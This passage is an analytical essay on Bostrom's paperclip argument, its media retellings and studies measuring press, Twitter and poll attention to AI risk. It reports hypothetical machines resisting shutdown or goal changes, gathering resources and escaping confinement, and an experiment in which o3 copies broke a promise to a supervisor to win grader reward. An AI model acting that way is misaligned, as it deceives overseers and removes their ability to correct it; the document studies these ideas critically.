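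In Bostrom's paper, the machine makes paperclips because its programmers gave it the wrong goal, not because someone ordered paperclips and got too many. The paperclips stand for anything that has little value to people in such quantities. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could then help against other dangers, such as the use of nanotechnology in war. He was gloomier by 2014, when he compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb in his book *Superintelligence*.

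### Six premises

Taken together, the paper and the book give an argument with roughly six premises.

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. The machine has a single top goal and judges every option by it.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine can have a foolish one.
4. The makers get the goal wrong and leave out things that people care about.
5. Whatever the goal is, the machine will usually do better at it with more resources, and if nobody switches it off or changes its goal.
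6. The machine is so far ahead of people that they can't stop it.

If all six hold, the machine uses up what people need to live, or removes the people because they might interfere.

The orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's book is the idea that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. Because the thesis is only about what is possible, someone could accept it and still expect developers to choose good goals and install them correctly. But it rules out the idea that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to drop a silly goal.

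In the 2003 paper, Bostrom explains why a machine would protect its goal. If its goal is X, and changing that goal to Y would make X less likely, then the change is a bad move judged by the goal it has now. Bostrom presented this as reassuring, since a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but by the same reasoning the paperclip machine would resist changes to its own goal. The paper discusses resources only through the paperclip example. Bostrom made the general claim about them in his 2014 book, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar one in 2008. Energy, raw materials and computing power are useful for making paperclips, curing diseases or proving theorems, and a machine can do none of these while it is switched off. This is a tendency, and not every system would necessarily act on it.

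Several of the other premises are explicitly conditional. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that there was no good ground for giving superintelligence a "negligible probability" within the lifetime of people then alive, which is a weaker claim than predicting it. He thought it plausible that the first superintelligence would be very powerful, and "quite possibly" unrivalled. The programmers' mistake is one way things could go wrong. The reasoning about goal protection applies only if the machine has an explicit goal structure with a clear top goal. Bostrom doubted that humans have such a structure, but recommended that designers build it into machines.

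The paperclips illustrate the argument rather than forecast anything, and staples would do just as well. *Superintelligence* doesn't predict when such a machine will be built either. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016), a reply to a sceptical colleague, quotes Bostrom's statement that his argument does not assume "we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

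### Paperclips, spam, cancer and handwriting

The book reached American shops in September 2014, and the best-known retellings followed within about five months. Chen's (2014) article for the Chronicle of Higher Education, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, stayed close to the original. Her machine collects paper clips, works out that it could get more if it were smarter, and improves its own algorithm. Then it buys clips, steals them and perhaps turns the earth into a factory. She reports Bostrom's view that the danger comes less from evil motives than from a powerful, nonhuman agent that "lacks common sense". The phrase is unfortunate because a machine that can outwit every government must understand the world very well. It lacks any reason to care what people wanted.

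Elon Musk told his version of the story on 8 October 2014, at a Vanity Fair event in San Francisco. That August he had recommended Bostrom's book in a tweet that also compared AI with nuclear weapons. When the writer Walter Isaacson asked him why AI was dangerous, Musk described a superintelligent machine, particularly one engaged in "recursive self-improvement", meaning that it keeps making itself cleverer. Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans* quotes him supposing that the machine's function was something like getting rid of spam e-mail, and that it determined that the best way to do this was to get rid of humans. International Business Times' *Elon Musk* reports that the crowd laughed.

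Journalists lost some of the meaning of Musk's example within a day. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014), a short item in Fortune, began with HAL, Skynet and the machines from *The Matrix*, then told readers that the danger could be as simple as the program they use to erase spam. Musk had been talking about a superintelligence given the job of filtering spam, not the filters people already had. International Business Times wrote that AI could delete humans "like Spam Email", which garbles Musk's joke, because in his example humans are the source of the spam.

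In November, New York Times columnist Nick Bilton asked readers to imagine a medical robot programmed to get rid of cancer. The robot concludes that the best method is to exterminate everyone genetically prone to the disease.

Musk and Bilton changed the logic of the story. In their versions, killing people achieves the goal directly, since without people there is no spam and no human cancer. Bostrom's paperclip goal has nothing to do with people, who die because they are in the way or because the machine can use their atoms. A reader of the cancer story might reasonably decide that engineers should add a rule against killing patients. No such simple rule would fix the paperclip machine, because almost any goal would do the same damage and nobody can list everything the machine must leave alone. Musk and Bilton chose the kind of example that fits in a sentence, but Bostrom's book contains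 both kinds. In one of its examples, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces.

Tim Urban's long essay for the website Wait But Why (2015) tells the story of Turry, a machine with a robotic arm that a small company trains to write "We love our customers" by hand. Turry's goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep improving. The engineers break their own safety rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later, everyone on earth dies within a day, and the machine then covers the planet with neat stacks of notes.

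Urban then explains why, using all six premises. Turry's goal never changes. Humans could dismantle the machine or rewrite its code, and their atoms are useful, so for Turry, killing them to make solar panels is like a person killing a lettuce to make a salad. Urban borrowed much of the plot from Bostrom, including the secret preparation and the sudden strike. Turry kills people with self-replicating nanobots that release poison gas. Urban's essay also discusses "gray goo", the older scenario in which nanobots eat all life. Eric Drexler, the engineer who coined the term, wrote to Urban that gray goo was a scare story that "belongs with the zombies".

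Urban is less careful than Bostrom about the conditions. He writes that almost any AI would be unfriendly unless someone carefully designed it not to be, and that trying to contain a superintelligence is "laughable". He also presents Turry as exactly the kind of scenario that terrifies Hawking, although Hawking had said nothing about a machine's goals in his BBC interview a month earlier. Elsewhere in the essay, he treats a wonderful outcome as a real possibility and admits that the prospect of not dying tempts him to hurry.

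| Retelling | Premises it kept | Premises it dropped | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's paperclip collector, September 2014 | Superintelligence, nonhuman motives, a badly chosen goal, the use of more resources | Resistance to shutdown or to a change of goal | A lack of "common sense" |
| Musk's spam remover, October 2014 | Superintelligence, as a condition; a badly chosen goal | Resources, resistance to shutdown, why nobody could stop it | Killing people achieves the goal directly |
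| Bilton's cancer robot, November 2014 | A badly chosen goal | Superintelligence, resources, resistance to shutdown | A robot; killing people achieves the goal directly |
| Wait But Why's handwriting machine, January 2015 | All six | None, but much of the conditional wording | Nanobots, poison gas, a secret plan |

### The comparison with The Terminator

None of these machines hates anyone, which is the main reason writers on AI risk disliked the pictures of film robots. Urban calls a malicious AI "the plot of every AI movie" and says nobody who warns about AI is talking about one. Dafoe and Russell blame the media for the idea that the risk requires "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". On their account, the risk comes from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with results that may be unpredictable and irreversible. A reply to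 the sceptic Michael Shermer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists the "evil" superintelligence as a myth and rejects the idea that a machine would need consciousness or emotions to be dangerous.

Newspapers did carry the correction that AI could be dangerous without being malicious. In February 2015 The Independent reported the theorist Benjamin Bratton's view that AI could endanger people because people are stupid, not because AI is clever and evil. Nerlich found a later remark by Hawking, also in the British press, that the real risk is competence, not malice.

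A machine needs no feelings to pursue a badly chosen goal. The film can mislead viewers by presenting the danger as hatred, because they may then be reassured to hear that computers have no feelings. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, said on a podcast in 2021 that the films had damaged work on the subject because people who think of them conclude that the whole idea is ridiculous.

A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, thinks this is wrong and cites the scripts as evidence. In the first film, Skynet "saw all people as a threat" and decided to exterminate them. In the second, Skynet fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. The motive in both is self-preservation, which is close to Bostrom's premise about shutdown. HAL also turns on its crew in *2001* because they discuss disconnecting it, which would endanger the mission. According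 to skluug, critics may be confusing Skynet with the machines in *The Matrix*, one of which calls humanity a plague.

skluug also makes a tactical argument, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how asteroid defence won political support in the 1990s, at about the time of the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. People already know a story in which machines become more powerful than humans and don't share their aims. Telling them that the real concern is nothing like that story, and then describing machines that kill everyone, is likely to confuse them. skluug suspects that many of these denials come from a fear of sounding crazy, and considers that a dishonest reason to make them.

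Rejecting the comparison to *The Terminator* has also caused mistakes. Dylan Matthews argued in a Vox article that an AI disaster would not look like the film, and he described a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek "influence". Matthews took this to mean persuading people, but Christiano replied that he had meant power over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example.

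skluug is right about Skynet's motive, but few newspaper readers in 2012 or 2015 had the dialogue in mind. They saw a red-eyed skull beside a headline, and a still photograph can't convey that the machine is only protecting itself. The film also leaves out what is distinctive about the perverse optimizer, which is that the goal looked harmless when people chose it. And the war is a roughly fair fight. skluug concedes this, and remarks that the real concern would then be worse than the film.

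### Would it not know what people meant?

A common objection is that a machine that understands people well enough to deceive them must also understand that nobody wanted the planet turned into paperclips. The psychologist Steven Pinker made roughly this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Part of the idea had already appeared in Bostrom's own work. In 2003 he suggested asking a superintelligence to help work out the "real intention" behind a request, so that clumsy wording would matter less.

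In his 2014 book he answers that a machine may understand what its programmers meant and still not act on it, because its goal is whatever they actually installed. Similarly, people know that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraception. He is right that knowing a wish is different from wanting to fulfil it, but his reply makes the argument depend on how the machine gets its goals rather than on what it understands. If programmers have to write the goal in code before the machine understands anything, they will probably get it wrong. If they can first train a system to understand ordinary language and then give it instructions, clumsy wording is a smaller problem. Today's chatbots work more like this, and one that is asked to get rid of spam suggests a filter. The objection therefore seriously weakens the stories about spam and cancer, but it weakens the 2003 version less, because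 there the wrong goal is already inside the machine.

### The capability that the story needs

The other serious objection is that Urban's story assumes its most important step, Turry's leap from handwriting practice to nanotechnology in a few weeks. Bart Selman, who helped to write the 2015 open letter, told Popular Science that people who expect such a leap confuse what is possible in principle with what anyone can carry out. He compared research on it to a physicist's calculations about some cosmic cataclysm. He also thought there might be fundamental barriers to computers becoming great programmers or mathematicians. AI systems have since overcome these, but that does not settle his doubt about sudden, runaway self-improvement.

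The evidence that nobody could contain the machine is also thin. In 2003 Bostrom cited "preliminary experimental evidence" that a superintelligence confined to a text interface could talk its way out. The evidence was a role-playing exercise in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI and persuaded people to release him. He didn't publish the conversations.

Defenders reply that the argument concerns only what would happen if someone built such a machine, so doubts about whether or when that will happen do not refute it. Bostrom added that the stakes would justify serious thought even if the probability were small. This is reasonable, but readers cannot judge how worried to be without some estimate of how likely the machine is. The retellings mostly conveyed the worry without giving that estimate.

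The problem of a badly chosen goal does not require superintelligence or the end of the world. Selman's concern about over-eager systems requires only that engineers give a system a fairly high-level goal, and he considered it reasonable to research how to stop such systems from reaching their goals by drastic and unexpected means. The problem has since become ordinary teaching material. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, introduces it with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, his water and his daughter.

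### Reward-seeking in trained models

Recent experiments have examined how a trained system might come to pursue something its makers did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and further trained copies on invented documents. Some copies read that the grader rewards finishing the task while company leaders prefer honesty, and others read that the grader rewards honesty while the leaders prefer finishing. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking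 a promise to a supervisor. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect may not be general, since *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to reproduce it with the open model Olmo 3. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This work bears on the premise that a system can end up with a goal its makers did not intend. It also supports Bostrom's reply about understanding, because the o3 models sometimes acknowledged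 in their reasoning that their developers wanted something else, and still chose what they believed the grader rewarded. But these models weren't following an instruction too literally, and the experiments did not test whether a system would gather resources, resist shutdown or become too powerful for anyone to stop.

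## Counting the coverage in newspapers and on Twitter

Krakovna (2015) complained in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, that the media "relentlessly focuses" on the worries of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. Most people who had read about the "Terminator centre" or the open letter would probably have agreed with her. But such an impression can be wrong about the typical article, and several groups of researchers have counted the coverage instead. If alarm dominated the coverage, as the amplification framework suggests, most articles about AI should be pessimistic, or should at least discuss risks more than benefits.

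### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) draws on every article that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million. Fast and Horvitz, the organiser of the 2009 Asilomar meeting, extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They worked with paragraphs because a single sentence often lacks context, and people labelling a whole article tend to miss the relevant passage.

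Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then read each paragraph independently, each earning 15 cents per paragraph. They rated how closely it concerned AI and placed its attitude to AI's future on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. They also marked which of eight hopes and seven concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was loss of control, with Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples. Fast and Horvitz discarded the paragraphs that weren't about AI and grouped the rest by article and year. They called an article optimistic if its average rating was above the middle of the scale, and pessimistic if below.

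Coverage of AI in the New York Times fell to its lowest level in 1995 and began to climb steeply in late 2009, after which both optimistic and pessimistic articles became much more common. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, contrary to the prediction that alarm would dominate. But a report on a breakthrough in speech recognition, or on the time a self-driving car might save, counted as optimistic even if the writer had never considered the dangers of superintelligence.

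The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. But the workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, less than 3% of the paragraphs they read. The examples Fast and Horvitz quote from these articles include the 2009 report on the Asilomar meeting, which Horvitz himself organized.

An invented newspaper shows how total coverage, the share of it that is alarmed and the number of alarmed articles can all move differently.

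| | Articles about AI | Alarmed articles | Alarmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Second year | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Third year | 120 | 30 | 25% |

In the second year, a regular reader of this newspaper sees three times as many alarming articles as before, although they make up a smaller share of its AI coverage. In the third year the share jumps, but only because the paper publishes less about other aspects of AI, and the number of alarming articles stays the same. An accusation that journalists are biased is a claim about the share, but the number matters more if repetition makes people worry, as Kasperson and colleagues thought. At the New York Times after 2009, total coverage of AI and the share that mentioned loss of control both rose, so the number of articles mentioning it must have grown faster than either.

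### One vote out of three

The workers often disagreed about hopes and concerns, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three needed to tick a box before it counted. They tested the options on one concern, military applications, by rereading every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked. When they accepted a single vote, 81% of the labels were right. Requiring two votes made every label right but missed 41% of the genuine mentions, and requiring all three missed 82%. They chose to accept one vote because many concerns were so rare in the newspaper that a stricter rule would have left almost nothing to plot.

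About a fifth of the labels for military applications were therefore wrong, and Fast and Horvitz report no such test for loss of control in the newspaper. If the same precision applied, about 187 of the 231 mentions would be genuine. Precision may well have been lower, because people can reasonably differ over whether a paragraph about an unpredictable program expresses a fear of losing control, whereas a paragraph about a military drone is easy to recognise. They also didn't check the paragraphs that no worker had ticked, so they can't say how many mentions all three workers missed.

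These errors probably didn't create the upward trend. If false labels made up a steady percentage of AI articles each year, they would make a rise look smaller than it was. The exact multiple is less certain, because there were so few mentions in the 1980s that a handful of wrong labels could change it considerably.

Fast and Horvitz also looked for the trend on the discussion site Reddit. They used the labelled newspaper paragraphs to train a program to recognise talk of losing control of AI, and accepted only classifications with at least 90% confidence. The program's precision was 0.8 on 100 Reddit posts that they labelled by hand. They then ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence", and found that the share about loss of control changed in much the same way as in the newspaper.

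They offer this as some evidence that their findings extend beyond the New York Times, but the evidence is modest. Reddit users often post news articles and argue about them, so a rise on the site could simply be Reddit amplifying newspaper coverage. The program was also trained on newspaper prose, so it would most easily find posts that resembled it. The paper's title uses the word "perception", which is a larger claim than a count of articles and posts can support.

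Worry that AI would take people's jobs increased sharply alongside worry about loss of control, and so did hope that AI would improve healthcare. Fast and Horvitz also listed subject keywords that were unusually common on AI articles in each period. The list for 2010 to 2015 includes "doomsday", alongside "driverless vehicles", "start-ups" and "prostheses", although a keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify. The association with "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, well before the press began covering existential risk.

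### Smaller samples

Other researchers counted fewer articles but read them in full. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) searched five American newspapers for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to September 2018 and drew a sample of 399 articles. Three trained graduate students recorded the topics, risks and benefits in each. Business was the most common main topic, followed by science and technology. At least one benefit appeared in 52.9% of the articles and at least one risk in 47.6%. The gap may be smaller, because the paper also divides the articles into those with risks only, benefits only, both and neither, and these groups add up to 48.9% for benefits and 47.1% for risks.

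The risks mentioned most often were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and threats to privacy. Only 34 articles were mainly about threats, and half of those also discussed benefits. Chuan and colleagues also had the students rate how specifically each article described a risk. Articles were fairly concrete about jobs, privacy and misuse, but vague about threats to human existence and about AI running out of control. *AI in the Headlines*, a study of how the media portrayed the ethics of AI, similarly described the coverage it examined as fairly realistic and practical, but shallow.

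These percentages are a poor guide to coverage from 2010 to 2015, because the paper's yearly figures imply that only 63 of the 399 articles come from those six years, and 332 from 2016 onwards. The sample has just ten articles from 2014, the year of Hawking's and Musk's best-known warnings, and business was the main topic of six of them. The students judged most of the articles from before 2015 positive or mixed, and negative ones became more common later, especially in 2018. Ten articles are too few to show how the press covered AI in 2014, but they don't suggest widespread panic.

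The sample also can't settle Krakovna's complaint about celebrities. People from companies were cited most often, in 64.7% of the articles, compared with 29.1% for scientists. But business people and celebrities were separate categories, and Musk could have been counted in either.

For *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) searched three newspapers and CNN transcripts for items from 2007 to 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening. Obozintsev then looked for storylines, or frames, in a tenth of the results, 64 items in all. The most common frame was social progress, which appeared in 43 items, or 67% (the thesis incorrectly gives 57%). The Pandora's box frame came second, with 21 items, or 33%. An item could contain several frames, so some of the 21 may also have contained the social progress frame.

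The figure for Pandora's box is not very reliable, because when a second person also labelled a fifth of the sample, the two agreed on this frame little more often than they would have by chance. Raw agreement can still look high in such cases, since two people who each mark a rare frame absent from most articles will often agree without having noticed the same things. The frame was also broad. Obozintsev's examples include a November 2014 New York Times article about automated weapons, which specialists feared would become hard to control, so not all of the 21 items were about superintelligence.

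Only nine of the 64 items (14%) mentioned films, and five of those nine used the Pandora's box frame. In the LessWrong reader's tally of articles about the Cambridge centre, eleven out of sixteen mentioned the Terminator films. Both counts can be right because the tally included tabloids and technology sites and covered a single event that was easy to compare to the films, whereas the thesis sampled eleven years of mostly serious newspapers, which also wrote about chatbots and corporate strategy.

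In 2020 Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal tested the claim that the media were biased against AI. They ran sentiment analysis, in which software scores how positive or negative a text is, on news about AI and found no support for the claim. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) points out that such software is often a black box, so it is hard to tell what its scores measure. A calm article about human extinction could score as more positive than an irritable review of a phone assistant. The terms "bias" and "amplification" also imply a correct level to compare with, which sentiment analysis doesn't establish.

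The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on the same newspaper. Chuan and colleagues took well over half of their articles from the New York Times, and so did Obozintsev. Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed the earlier research and found that most studies described the coverage as positive overall, but that six of the most comprehensive used the New York Times as their main source. Much of the public reads free websites instead. The Sun, Fox News, the Register and the Next Web, which supplied some of the most lurid stories of 2012, appear in none of these samples. The counts show that alarm did not dominate America's leading newspapers, but they don't show what people who got their news from tabloids or technology blogs would have seen.

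Counting articles also gives each one equal weight, so a short item about a new start-up counts as much as an interview with Hawking that other outlets copied, even though the interview reached many more people.

### Twitter after the autumn of 2014

In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, Neri and Cozman (2020) applied the social amplification framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when users began to associate AI with risk, and what sort of risk they had in mind. The perceived risk was mostly existential, and this perception became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. Neri and Cozman attribute this to experts who took public positions. They call these experts the "real movers" of how people perceived the risk, because no actual disaster had caused the perception.

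The date fits the news, since Musk told his story about the spam remover in October 2014 and the BBC broadcast Hawking's warning in December. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published that December, reported that recent comments by Musk and Hawking, together with Bostrom's new book, had "the media buzzing". If these were the people who moved opinion on Twitter, the word "experts" fits Bostrom, who had studied the subject for years, better than Musk or Hawking, who were prestigious commentators.

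Neri and Cozman's claim about disasters is well supported. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped make American share prices plunge and recover within minutes. The accident caused real losses, and it would have been a natural starting point for public worry about machines that act faster than people can supervise them. Yet the image that took hold four years later was of extinction, which nobody had experienced.

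Showing that the statements caused the change is harder with this kind of data. A word search can show when "AI" and "risk" began to appear together, but it can't separate the effects of Musk's remark, the articles about it, Bostrom's book, new films and real progress in AI, which all arrived within about a year. It also counts tweets that mock Musk along with tweets that agree with him, because both contain the same words. Twitter also grew enormously after 2007, so a raw count of almost any subject would have gone up. Researchers could get closer to causes by tracing who repeated whose message, or by comparing AI with a similar technology that no celebrity had warned about. Neri and Cozman say that reconstructing how the message spread would take a further study that includes a network analysis.

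Other counts from Twitter make existential risk look marginal. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) includes a small sample of 300 tweets from three weeks in April and May 2019. Only 172 were about artificial intelligence, because "AI" has other meanings, such as the nickname of the basketball player Allen Iverson. Of those 172, eight (about 5%) concerned existential risk, six concerned economic inequality, and seven concerned oppression and discrimination. *Tweeting AI* (2017) compared posts by experts and ordinary users, and found that the ordinary users worried mostly about the effects of automation.

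The hand-labelled sample doesn't really contradict Neri and Cozman. They asked which risk people had in mind when they connected AI with risk, while the 2019 check measured how much of all talk about AI concerned existential risk. Existential risk could be the leading example of danger and still take up a twentieth of the conversation. Even in the small sample, it came slightly ahead of the two other issues the researchers looked for. The finding about automation is a more serious conflict, since it puts a different worry first. Neri and Cozman's result depends partly on which words count as talk of risk, because a person who fears losing a job to a machine may well say so without mentioning "risk".

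### Why the counts disagree

Studies differ even on when coverage took off. Fast and Horvitz put it in late 2009. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, most earlier research found a surge that began between 2014 and 2016. Chuan and colleagues found that the number of articles grew mainly from 2016, and Nerlich's graph of articles worldwide about existential risk rises only from about 2017.

The findings differ partly because the studies covered different years and measured different things. Chuan and colleagues sampled articles in proportion to each year's coverage, and their sample has 4 from 2009, 10 from 2014 and 142 from 2018. The increase from 4 to 10 would look like a boom to someone whose data stopped in 2014, but it is barely visible on a graph that runs to 142. Fast and Horvitz's data ended in May 2016, before most of the later growth. They also measured AI articles as a percentage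 of everything the newspaper printed, whereas the others mostly counted articles. Nerlich counted only coverage that used the phrase "existential risk", which took years to spread beyond Oxford and Cambridge.

The balance between hope and fear also depends on the measure. Fast and Horvitz gave each article a single position between pessimism and optimism, so a mostly cheerful article with one worried paragraph usually counted as optimistic. Chuan and colleagues recorded any risk and any benefit, so the same article counted once on each side, which brings the two totals closer together. The two studies also cover different years. Given these differences, the change in the ratio of hope to fear, from two or three to one in the first study to nearly equal in the second, is not evidence that the press had become gloomier.

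Their results on loss of control are more consistent. Fast and Horvitz found that discussion of it was rare but increasing, and Chuan and colleagues found that articles mentioning such dangers said little about how they would arise. Those studies and Obozintsev's all contradict the idea that newspapers wrote about AI mainly as a threat, though none rules out the possibility that nearly everyone heard about a few alarming stories.

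### After ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 led to far more coverage than anything between 2010 and 2015. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles about AI, published in the six months before and after the launch, from eighteen of the most visited free English-language news sites. Their sample therefore includes the Sun, the Daily Mail and Fox News but not the New York Times. The monthly average rose more than sixfold, from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. They found the articles through Google's search engine, which may favour recent ones and so could exaggerate the increase.

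They then used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or someone being at risk. The share of articles containing at least one sentence with a label related to danger rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% afterwards. That share grew by less than a fifth, but the monthly averages imply that the number of articles touching on danger rose more than sevenfold, from about 50 a month to about 377. Warnings tripled as a share of the labels.

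A sentence about danger may describe AI as the remedy, for example when a program detects fraud. Two people therefore read 200 sentences about danger from each period to judge whether AI was the source. One judged that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the change came from specific abuses that the new chatbots made easier, such as e-mail fraud and cheating in exams. But the share of sentences about broad or unexplained threats from AI also roughly doubled. Chuan and colleagues had found similar vagueness in the earlier newspapers. The data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction appeared, so the study can't show how the press handled it.

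Existential risk was still a small part of news coverage of AI's harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 that reported harms. Of these, 7.24% mentioned existential risks, while 50.6% mentioned societal risks, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and 32.9% mentioned legal risks and threats to people's rights. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

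The 7.24% is a share of the articles about harm, and equals a little under 3% of all the articles about AI. It is also approximate, because about 15% of the model's labels were plainly wrong when the researchers checked a sample of 1,060 harms. Still, errors of that size can't explain the gap between 7% and 50%.

This result can be compared only loosely with Neri and Cozman's, since one study covers tweets and the other covers news articles, so together they are weak evidence that the press had outgrown its fixation on extinction. Still, existential risk could plausibly have lost its leading place among the dangers because journalists had many more actual harms to report by 2022. Deepfakes, wrongful arrests and faked voices filled space that in 2014 had gone largely to speculation. Existential risk could lose share even as the number of articles about it kept growing, and about 1,180 articles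 in under three years is far more than most readers would have seen before 2015.

How prominent existential risk appears in news coverage depends on how the articles are categorized. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second paper by the same researchers, examined 12,385 articles about AI's harms from six countries over the same period, but used a different list of risks. That list groups extinction and loss of control with ordinary failures in a category for unsafe or unreliable systems, which accounted for 20% of the American articles. Treating that figure as a count of existential risk would make the subject seem nearly three times as prominent as the first paper found. Within the category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about how easily users could get round ChatGPT's safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about the end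 of humankind.

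## What opinion polls recorded

The best evidence that the coverage made people more worried about AI would be the same poll question asked before 2010 and again after 2015, but no such pair of polls seems to exist for extinction. Pollsters began asking about it only after the press had taken it up, and some early polls were reactions to particular headlines. In December 2014, the month of Hawking's BBC interview, the polling firm YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed with his prediction that AI could end humanity. In YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead*, 27% answered that it "probably would" and 50% that it "probably would not". The headline used the figure for the most worried age group, the under-30s (38%, compared with 17% of over-65s), so pollsters can also amplify concern about a risk.

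### Who had heard about AI in 2015

Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a more useful poll. Interviewers telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, less than three months after the open letter. They asked how worried people were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat" to the existence of the human race. In total, 44% were worried (16% very and 28% somewhat) and 55% were not.

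The interviewers also asked how much people had read or heard about recent developments in AI. Only 12% answered "a lot", 35% had heard nothing at all, and 30% did not know the term "artificial intelligence". Hawking's and Musk's warnings were only months old, but much of the public had evidently missed the whole subject. Monmouth University also published the answers on extinction separately for each level of exposure:

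| Heard about recent AI developments | People (approx.) | Very worried | Somewhat worried | Worried in total | Not at all worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 120 | 19% | 25% | 44% | 35% |
| A little | 530 | 14% | 28% | 42% | 25% |
| Nothing | 350 | 19% | 28% | 47% | 27% |

The total is nearly the same in all three rows, though slightly higher among people who had heard nothing. If reading about AI simply made people more worried, the total should be highest in the top row and lowest in the bottom one.

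The 44% in the top row comes from only 120 people. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. Here it gives about 9 percentage points, or a range of 35% to 53%. That range is too narrow because the formula ignores weighting, which makes a sample resemble the population but also makes its results less precise. Monmouth ignored weighting when it reported a margin of 3.1 points for the whole 2015 sample. When it repeated the poll in 2023, it accounted for weighting and reported 5.7 points, about 1.65 times what the formula gives. With the same correction, the margin for the 120 people would be about 15 points.

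The other two groups are larger, so comparing them is safer. People who had heard a little were five points less worried than people who had heard nothing, a difference with a simple margin of error of about seven points. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a large effect from exposure.

The coverage may have had a small effect on worry that differences in education hide. Only 28% of college graduates were worried, compared with 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school, and graduates were also much more likely to have heard a lot. Judging from Monmouth's breakdowns, graduates made up about half of the people who had heard a lot. If worry depended on education alone, roughly 39% of that group would have been worried. The actual figure is five points higher, which might be an effect of the coverage but is well within the margin of error.

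Having heard about "recent developments" is also a poor measure of exposure to alarm. Someone who had heard a lot might have been reading about Siri and driverless cars, and coverage of AI in the New York Times, at least, was more often hopeful than gloomy. The top row has the most people who were not at all worried, and as many very worried people as the bottom row. Hearing a lot may have alarmed some people and made others dismiss the idea, leaving the average unchanged, but the difference in the "not at all" column is barely larger than the simple margin of error and smaller than a corrected one.

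The table also can't rule out an indirect effect. People who read no articles about AI could have heard Hawking's warning from a friend, and most of them already knew the idea of killer robots. If worry spreads through conversation and entertainment, readers and non-readers can be equally worried even if newspapers started the worry. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to randomly assign who sees an alarming message, as they have done in experiments.

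In later online polls, by contrast, people who used AI more or said they knew more about it were more concerned. In April 2023, YouGov reported that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of people who never used them. MarketingProfs, summarising a YouGov survey from late 2024, put concern at 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% among everyone. This looks like an effect of exposure, but using a chatbot is different from reading warnings about one. Age could also account for part of it, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned in the 2023 poll, compared with 30% of those over 65, and the younger group probably used the tools more.

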